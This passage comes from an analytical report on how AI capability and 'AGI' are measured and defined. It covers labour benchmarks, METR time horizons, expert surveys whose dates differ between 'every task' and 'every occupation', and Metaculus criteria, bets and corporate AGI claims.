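Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the setup. In the first round, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and some had a default limit of one hour. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also supplied more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize the first one's work. These changes make the later scores a better guide to what a customer could get from AI, but they also make it harder to tell how much the models alone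 improved.

### How GDPval chose its occupations and tasks

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, starts from official statistics instead of a marketplace. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total earnings, which gave them 44 occupations.

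A US government database lists the tasks in each occupation, and GPT-4o classified each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 per occupation.

The 60% rule selects occupations, but the test covers only their digital tasks. If a job has ten equally important tasks and six are digital, a system that matched experts on all six would still be unable to do the other four. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request supplies the full context, which workers often have to find for themselves, and the models did worse when given less context.

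Other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. They might sometimes have guessed, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. On 220 of the tasks, the graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better. A secondary source, *LLM Benchmark Watch*, lists GPT-5.5's score as 84.9%.

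The same model passed 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, but GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index excludes most writing and includes many visual projects. GDPval's tasks are also shorter, averaging seven hours compared with 29. Someone could cite GDPval to argue that AI matches professionals at "knowledge work", or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it fails at nearly all "remote work".

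### METR's time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

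A system that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do an experienced employee's full day of work.

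### Time horizons outside software

METR's main tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared them with tasks in other areas, using published scores from existing benchmarks and measured or estimated human times. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

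| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

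Videos have no meaningful horizon because a longer video did not make the questions much harder for AI. The other estimates are rough. The estimate for computer use depended heavily on a single benchmark, and METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. None of the benchmarks covered most of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

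The figures for software are also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR has since added longer tasks, but these are nearly too easy to test models as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 17.4 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55.1). METR had last logged an update in May, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

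### Extending a software trend to all work

A forecaster who extends the software trend to all work has to assume how far AI lags on other kinds of work and how quickly it is improving at them. Suppose the horizon for another kind of work is one-fiftieth as long as for software. It has to double 5.6 times to reach the current software level. That takes less than two years if it doubles every four months, but more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's software did.

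Computer use has improved quickly. People complete about 73% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, typically in under two minutes per task. When Epoch AI discussed this, the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 78.7% for GPT-5.5. A large gap in 2025 was therefore not necessarily lasting, though progress in this area does not show that AI systems will catch up in others.

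On the Remote Labor Index, the success rates of models from mid-2026 did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly, so some work has no time horizon to extend. The Center for AI Safety explains that AI could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecast for all work therefore needs separate estimates for each kind, and the date when AI can do all of it depends on the kind where AI progresses most slowly.

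### Why is ability so uneven?

One explanation is that developers improve a system's skills one area at a time, using training data and automatic checks on its answers. METR notes that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to raise scores on them through reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 were very uneven. It scored 23 points higher on AutomationBench but less than half a point higher on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test on which it scored only 60.3%.

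Others see a general ability that also improves performance on work the systems weren't trained to do. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, beat their predecessors on all 14 tests, which range from protein design to reading charts. On a simulated robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose greatly, which is hard to explain by automatic checking alone because no program can reliably judge its projects.

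Outsiders rarely know which tasks a company targeted in training. Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 at reading sheet music, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6. The gain could be a side effect of better vision, or OpenAI could have trained Astra on sheet music. Companies also choose which test results to publish, so a table of improvements may leave out areas that did not improve.

Both explanations can be partly true, and the practical question is how much systems improve at work their developers didn't target. The best evidence would come from a developer that left a whole kind of work out of training, as the FLAN researchers did with language tasks, and compared the result with a model trained on everything. A cheaper option is for developers to list the areas they trained for and let outsiders write tests in others. If scores on the outsiders' tests rose nearly as fast as scores in the listed areas,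 that would favour general ability.

Tests newer than a model's training data also help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6. The drop from 100% suggests familiarity may have helped on the older flaws, although the new ones may be harder. The rise from GPT-5.6's 5.5% is good evidence of improvement at new tasks, but in an area OpenAI clearly cared about.

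Private work from ordinary organizations would better test areas that developers haven't targeted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index. So a top score on an index is not enough for that work, but both explanations allow for such gaps. Repeating the test with later models would be more informative.

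### Freelance work is a selected slice

Freelance projects are closer to ordinary work than puzzles are, but clients mostly hire strangers online for work they can describe in a brief and hand over. Much of an employee's day goes to other things, such as settling a disagreement between colleagues or deciding which project to start. The Remote Labor Index narrows the selection further, because freelancers had to be willing and legally able to sell their past work, and Mazeika and colleagues kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they first collected from the freelancers.

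Demand for freelance work is also shifting as AI use grows, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. If clients stop hiring people for work that AI can do, the remaining projects will be harder for AI. Suppose AI can do 40 of 100 projects, and clients start using it themselves for 20 of those. AI can do 20 of the 80 projects still on the market, so its score on a new sample would be 25% instead of 40%, even though the AI had not become any worse.

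## Expert surveys that ask about every task or every occupation

Experts' estimates of when AI will be able to do all work depend heavily on how the survey question describes "all work". The best evidence of this comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers the question in two ways.

### Two definitions of the same event

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal took part in the survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some had to say when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", and others when it would reach "full automation of labor":

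- High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor means that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if no employer uses them.

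The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made of tasks. A nurse gives injections, notices when a patient is getting worse, and calms frightened relatives. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these. The second definition even refers to an occupation as "the task". If anything, full automation of labor should come slightly earlier, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

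The researchers' forecasts were nothing like this. They gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation only by 2116. Earlier surveys found similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

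The gap is too consistent to be an accident of one sample. Only 97 people answered the occupation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, but 774 answered it in 2023, when 1,714 answered the task question.

### How the forecasts were combined

Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance at three fixed dates. To get the forecasts of 2047 and 2116, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. People often call these years the median forecasts, but neither is the middle answer.

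An average curve can differ a lot from a typical person's view. Suppose two of five researchers give a 95% chance of full automation by 2060 and the other three give 5%. The average is 41%, but the middle answer is 5%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the original answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
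|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap is therefore in the answers themselves, though averaging affects its size. On the average curves, the dates for a 10% chance are ten years apart (2027 and 2037), while the median answers are 35 years apart. A minority who expect automation soon can raise an average to 10% by themselves.

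Asking for years instead of probabilities also changed the results. On the task question, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years when people gave years and after 34 when they gave probabilities. That 17-year difference is only a quarter of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

### What could explain the gap

The gap surprised the surveys' designers. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap."

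The two groups are unlikely to have held different views about AI, because the survey software assigned questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may not be typical of the field, but that applies equally to both groups. The difference in their answers probably comes from the questions or from how people understood them.

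#### People may picture different tasks

Readers may take "task" to mean a short, separate piece of work, such as translating a page or fixing a bug. "Occupation" suggests months of connected work, in which a person decides what to do next and deals with the consequences of earlier mistakes.

A respondent could believe that AI will soon do each piece of a job well and still doubt that it will do the whole job. Suppose a system completes each one-hour piece 95% of the time, and a week's work needs 40 pieces in a row with no chance to correct errors. The system would get through the week only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). Strictly, though, "run this shop for a year" is also a task, so "every task" already includes it.

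The survey cannot test this explanation, because nobody had to list the tasks they were thinking of. Economists who study automation also choose between judging tasks and judging whole occupations. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations in a well-known 2017 study, while others rated single tasks and then combined the ratings, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most in each job. A survey could use both approaches by asking some people when AI will be able to do each task on a list for one occupation, and asking other people about the occupation as a whole.

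#### "Every" may mean "most"

In ordinary speech, "AI can do everything" allows for exceptions. The survey allows a partial check on whether people read "every task" this way, because it also included 39 individual milestones, each with forecasts from about 250 people.

Researchers expected 33 of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. The other six were:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance |
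|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to do every task within 24 years and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics within 27. If "every task" includes the work of mathematicians, these forecasts are inconsistent, because AI could not do every task before it could solve such a problem. AI has since helped to solve such problems far sooner than predicted, but the forecasts still show what researchers believed at the time.

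The three-year difference is small and could be chance. The two questions also set different standards, since doing mathematics better than people is not quite the same as solving one famous problem. But "every task" covers thousands of tasks besides these 39, and some are probably harder, so a consistent forecast should have been well after 2050. This is fairly good evidence that many people did not take "every" literally.

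The forecast of 2116 for every occupation easily passes the same check. That makes it more consistent with the other answers, but not necessarily more accurate. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far AI had come towards human level in their own field since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median field would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the forecast for tasks. However, each person judged only one field, and the last field to reach human level could take far longer.

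A better test would ask one random group about "every task" and another about "90% of tasks". If the two groups gave nearly the same dates, people would be reading "every" as "most". Some surveys already state a percentage. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

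#### Occupations may suggest physical and social work

Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". A researcher who imagines tasks on a computer would give an earlier date than one who imagines plumbers.

The other answers give this limited support. Researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house in only 17 years and robots to fold laundry within ten. They also expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople well before it could replace AI researchers.

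Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Building and repair work was not in the top five. Healthcare and management involve a lot of contact with people, which may partly explain why they ranked above building and repair, but the most common category, computing and mathematics, is mainly desk work.

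Computing and mathematics is also the respondents' own field. People may know the hard parts of their own job best and underestimate the hard parts of other people's. If so, asking about occupations could lead researchers to give later dates because it makes them think about their own work.

#### The route to the question

Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupations group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they expected to be among the last that AI could replace, and gave a date for it. The tasks group had no such reminder of the hardest cases. Someone who has just said that AI will not be able to replace judges until 2120 can hardly say that it will replace everyone by 2050.

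This fits with the idea that people read "every" as "most", because naming an exception first makes it hard to forget. The published results are not enough to separate the effect of these earlier questions from the effect of the word "occupation". AI Impacts could separate them by skipping the earlier questions for a random half of the group.

Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. On average, people gave a 34.7% chance of AI doing every task within 20 years and a 12.3% chance of it doing every occupation. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, the chance of a disaster that stopped progress would have to be about 65% (1 − 12.3 ÷ 34.7), and few researchers can have thought such a disaster was that likely.

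Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace everyone. Even a specialist review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), contains this mistake. It describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment", which respondents were told to leave out.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Adamczewski found that for dates such as 2080 and 2100, many answers about occupations were close to 0% and many were close to 100%. Answers about tasks never split so sharply. The split may have arisen because some people pictured the very last job and others pictured work in general, but people who understood the question in the same way could also disagree this much.

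### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but it had not published the results when it wrote its *FAQ* in late 2025. The most recent large set of expert forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events.

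The panel's definition of AGI is much more detailed than either of AI Impacts' definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

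The 90% threshold applies to each occupation separately, so a system that did 99% of the tasks in all but one such occupation and 80% in the remaining one would not qualify.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would come before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

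Respondents also had to predict the panel's judgment, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040 and experts to argue about it for five more years should answer 2045.

A similar question from 2025 caused confusion. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an online discussion of the panel's launch, records that the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

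The panel has also underestimated progress on some benchmarks. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after that survey closed. This suggests that the panel's AGI dates may also be too late, though a programming test covers only a small part of what the panel's definition of AGI requires.

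### What a median date leaves out

A median date means little unless it comes with the class of tasks in the question. These four forecasts could all appear in the news as the date when experts expect "human-level AI":

| Who answered | What AI has to be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, for 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
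| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The 2030 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which describes the views of people who chose to enter its forecasting survey. They may expect faster progress than other people do. Only the two AI Impacts figures come from a single survey that randomly assigned respondents to questions, so only the difference between those two figures can be attributed to the questions.

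Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the wording only adds noise. But if people had different kinds of work in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either kind. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement.

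He also found that the forecast for tasks has been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. Many readers therefore learned that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, but far fewer that researchers in the same survey thought machines would probably still be unable to do some jobs in 2100.

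## Forecasting questions, bets and rules that had to define generality

Two people can answer the same survey question with different tasks in mind and never find out. In a forecasting contest or a bet, someone eventually has to decide who was right, so the people who set the question write resolution criteria, the conditions that will settle it.

### Four tests of "weakly general" AI

The best-known example is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked when someone would build and publicly announce a single AI system that could pass four tests, all supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

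| Test | Pass mark | What it seems to stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably passing a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Conversation on any subject |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90% correct | Common sense |
| SAT mathematics | As good as a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages | School-level reasoning, including reading diagrams |
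| Montezuma's Revenge | Exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Learning something new by trying it |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on this test. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the meaning of "it" from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which one "it" refers to, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases.

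Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps. The player earns points only after a long series of correct moves, so a program that presses buttons at random gets almost no feedback to learn from. The 100-hour limit rules out systems that master a game through enormous amounts of practice, as OpenAI Five did with Dota 2.

The SAT criterion originally had a limit too. The system's training data had to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it could include other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct. This was meant to make the exam at least partly new to the system. But developers rarely publish their training data, and people commenting on a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, doubted that any company would remove SAT questions just to satisfy Metaculus.

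By March 2026, the question no longer included the limit. Outsiders can check the criterion much more easily without it, but a pass shows only that the system is good at a familiar type of exam.

### What "unified" rules out

The four abilities have to belong to one "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This requirement is meant to exclude separate programs, one for each test, behind a single interface. The question states that it is not meant as an extra test of introspection.

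A developer could meet this condition by training a language model further on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would do all of them, so the system would be unified. But its developers would have prepared it for every test, so its success would not be developer-aware generalization. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, was "pretty confident" that a specially trained version of GPT-4 could meet the first three criteria.

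The Turing test partly closes the loophole because the judges can ask about anything, so a developer can't prepare a system by training it on only one type of problem. The protection depends on how long the test lasts and how hard the judges try, and the "weakly general" question leaves both fairly open.

The criteria can also exclude a system that most people would call general. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to admit that they are AI, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A company could have a model that can do most office work and never build a version that pretends to be human. All four tests are short compared with most jobs, so a system could instead pass them and still be unable to run a project for a month.

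### The Atari game

According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met all of the four criteria but the Atari game. That count depends on which Turing test he meant, since chatbots had passed some versions years earlier. Matuschak also saw the game as the obstacle for GPT-4, because the model was too slow to play in real time.

GPT-6 Astra played Montezuma's Revenge in September 2026. To meet the criterion, a system has to explore all 24 rooms, however high its score. It may use only the picture on the screen and the standard controls, so a harness that read the explorer's position from the game's memory would break the rules. The limit is "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which probably allows the game to pause while a model computes its next move, though this is not explicit. The same system also has to pass the other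 three tests.

The word "learn" causes another problem. In 2020, the obvious candidate was a system that started with no knowledge of the game, so the criterion was a reasonable test of learning. It is a much weaker test for a language model trained on the internet, because the model was probably trained on walkthroughs that describe the rooms and the order in which to collect the keys. It might explore the whole pyramid largely by recalling them. The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 avoid this problem because nobody has published a guide to them.

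### The stricter question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months later with harder criteria. A copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that they need to be "completable by at least some humans" instead of easy for a typical graduate:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it.
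- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of questions from many fields.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt.

The requirement to build the car greatly changes what the question measures. An AI that could do every desk job in the world would not meet the criteria if it could not control a robot well enough to build it.

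The standard of proof for the car is low, though. The system needs "general robotic capabilities", but one successful demonstration is enough. If a robot can build the car in a third of its attempts, developers who film three attempts have about a 70% chance of getting at least one success to publish (1 − (2/3)³). Even a robot that built the car every time might be unable to make a bed. The Turing test has the same mismatch, since the system must pass "reliably" but one well-designed demonstration is enough.

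On Manifold, another forecasting site, a small market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on "yes". Its author worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. None of the Metaculus question's four criteria tests directly for that ability. The question is stricter than the earlier one about performance and range, but it leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, the only part of the earlier list that required the system to learn a new skill during the test.

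### How the forecasts moved

Each date below is the community's median forecast at the time:

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |

The 2022 figures come from a report by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The later figures come from stored copies of the questions, including those from Metaculus in August 2025 and Longterm Wiki in February 2026.

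When Victor Li opened the betting market on "weak AGI", the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By late October 2025, it had moved to October 2027.

During 2025, the predicted date for the stricter question moved three years further into the future, even though AI systems improved a great deal. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about robots or Turing tests, different people may have been forecasting, or more of them may have read the criteria. Nobody knows how many forecasters answer the question in the title and how many answer the one the criteria define. The February 2025 forecast was also very uncertain, with its middle half running from 2026 to 2038.

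Li instead said he would resolve his market according to his own judgement and the view of most industry experts, whether or not the Metaculus criteria were met. He expected AI to deserve the label by the end of 2025, but he bet against it because he doubted that the experts would agree. The market price was therefore partly a forecast of expert opinion. Resolving a market by judgement avoids loopholes in a list of tests, but it brings back the vagueness that resolution criteria are supposed to remove.

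### The tournament question

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions over four months and tried to persuade one another. Its question about "advanced AI" combined the two Metaculus lists but left out the requirement to build a car. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours or less.

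Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts gave 2046. On the day the tournament's forecasts closed, the Metaculus median for the stricter question, which included a robot, was 2040. The criteria were so similar that most of this difference probably comes from who was forecasting and how they worked.

The tournament also provides evidence about definitions, because many of the same people answered several questions. Hadshar reports these median answers from superforecasters:

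| What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One system meets the four criteria | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% in one year | 3.8% by 2070 |

Superforecasters gave an even chance that a system would meet the four criteria by 2060, but only about a one-in-eight chance of full replacement by 2070. They thought a system could meet the criteria and still be far from able to do all human work.

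Part of the gap comes from how the forecasts were collected, not from the definitions. The last two forecasts come from a survey taken after the tournament, with no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between participants. The survey had 78 superforecasters, while only 32 to 34 answered the question about the four criteria. But a difference this large is hard to explain by the change of format alone, and the release of ChatGPT during the survey should have raised the later forecasts if it had any effect.

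### The Marcus-Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet about AI with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. In shortened form, AI has to be able to:

1. watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about it
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
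4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

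If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). An early forecast from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

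An AI that did every task except 7 to 9 perfectly would still be one short of the threshold, so Brundage cannot win without a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that very few people could do any of these three tasks, so success would be evidence of something closer to superintelligence. The objection is sound, because these tasks measure how well a system performs, and a person who will never win a Nobel Prize still has general intelligence.

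The other tasks test range better, and the fourth is one reading of "this system can learn new games" from the first section. Its "almost any new video game" is much broader than ARC-AGI-3's turn-based grids, so near-perfect scores on those grids are encouraging evidence but do not amount to completing the task.

The bet is looser than the Metaculus questions in one respect, since it doesn't require a single unified system. It requires that "there exist AI systems" that can perform eight of the tasks, so one system could write the legal briefs and another could play the games.

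On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, though, and the panel decides the outcome. The standards are also demanding. For example, Astra helped formalize a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the tenth task requires a system that can formalize arbitrary proofs.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

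OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made their claims about Astra without such criteria. At a briefing for reporters on 3 September 2026, Brockman said that future observers might date AGI to "about this model". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

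Brockman was less definite when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and pointed out that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had given the word legal consequences, which is a strong reason to define it. Without those consequences, OpenAI risks little by using the word loosely.

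Three days later, Huang posted "AGI has arrived", which Revell (2026) also covered in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot points out in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived then, Astra cannot have been the first system to qualify.

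Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it also criticizes Marcus, who had helped write the definition of AGI published by Hendrycks and colleagues, with its ten mental abilities, and then answered Huang with the ten tasks from the bet. Some of those tasks are much harder than the definition requires, so a system could meet the definition and still fail them.

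In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was doubtful because he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra can do every mental task, but not a claim that it can do most of them.

Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition is stable enough to test the claim against. She also criticized the definitions OpenAI has used. Its charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Johnson objected that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

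That definition is still specific enough to be useful. Anyone who adopts it needs evidence from a broad sample of paid work. In the most relevant test, the Remote Labor Index, Astra matched professionals on only 20.8% of projects. Those projects are not representative of the whole economy, so the result does not prove that Astra falls short, but it does not support the claim that Astra outperforms people at most work.

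Other researchers think AGI came much earlier. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google: "We got AGI when we started to have language." In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from performance, so he considers the first large language models general but not very capable.

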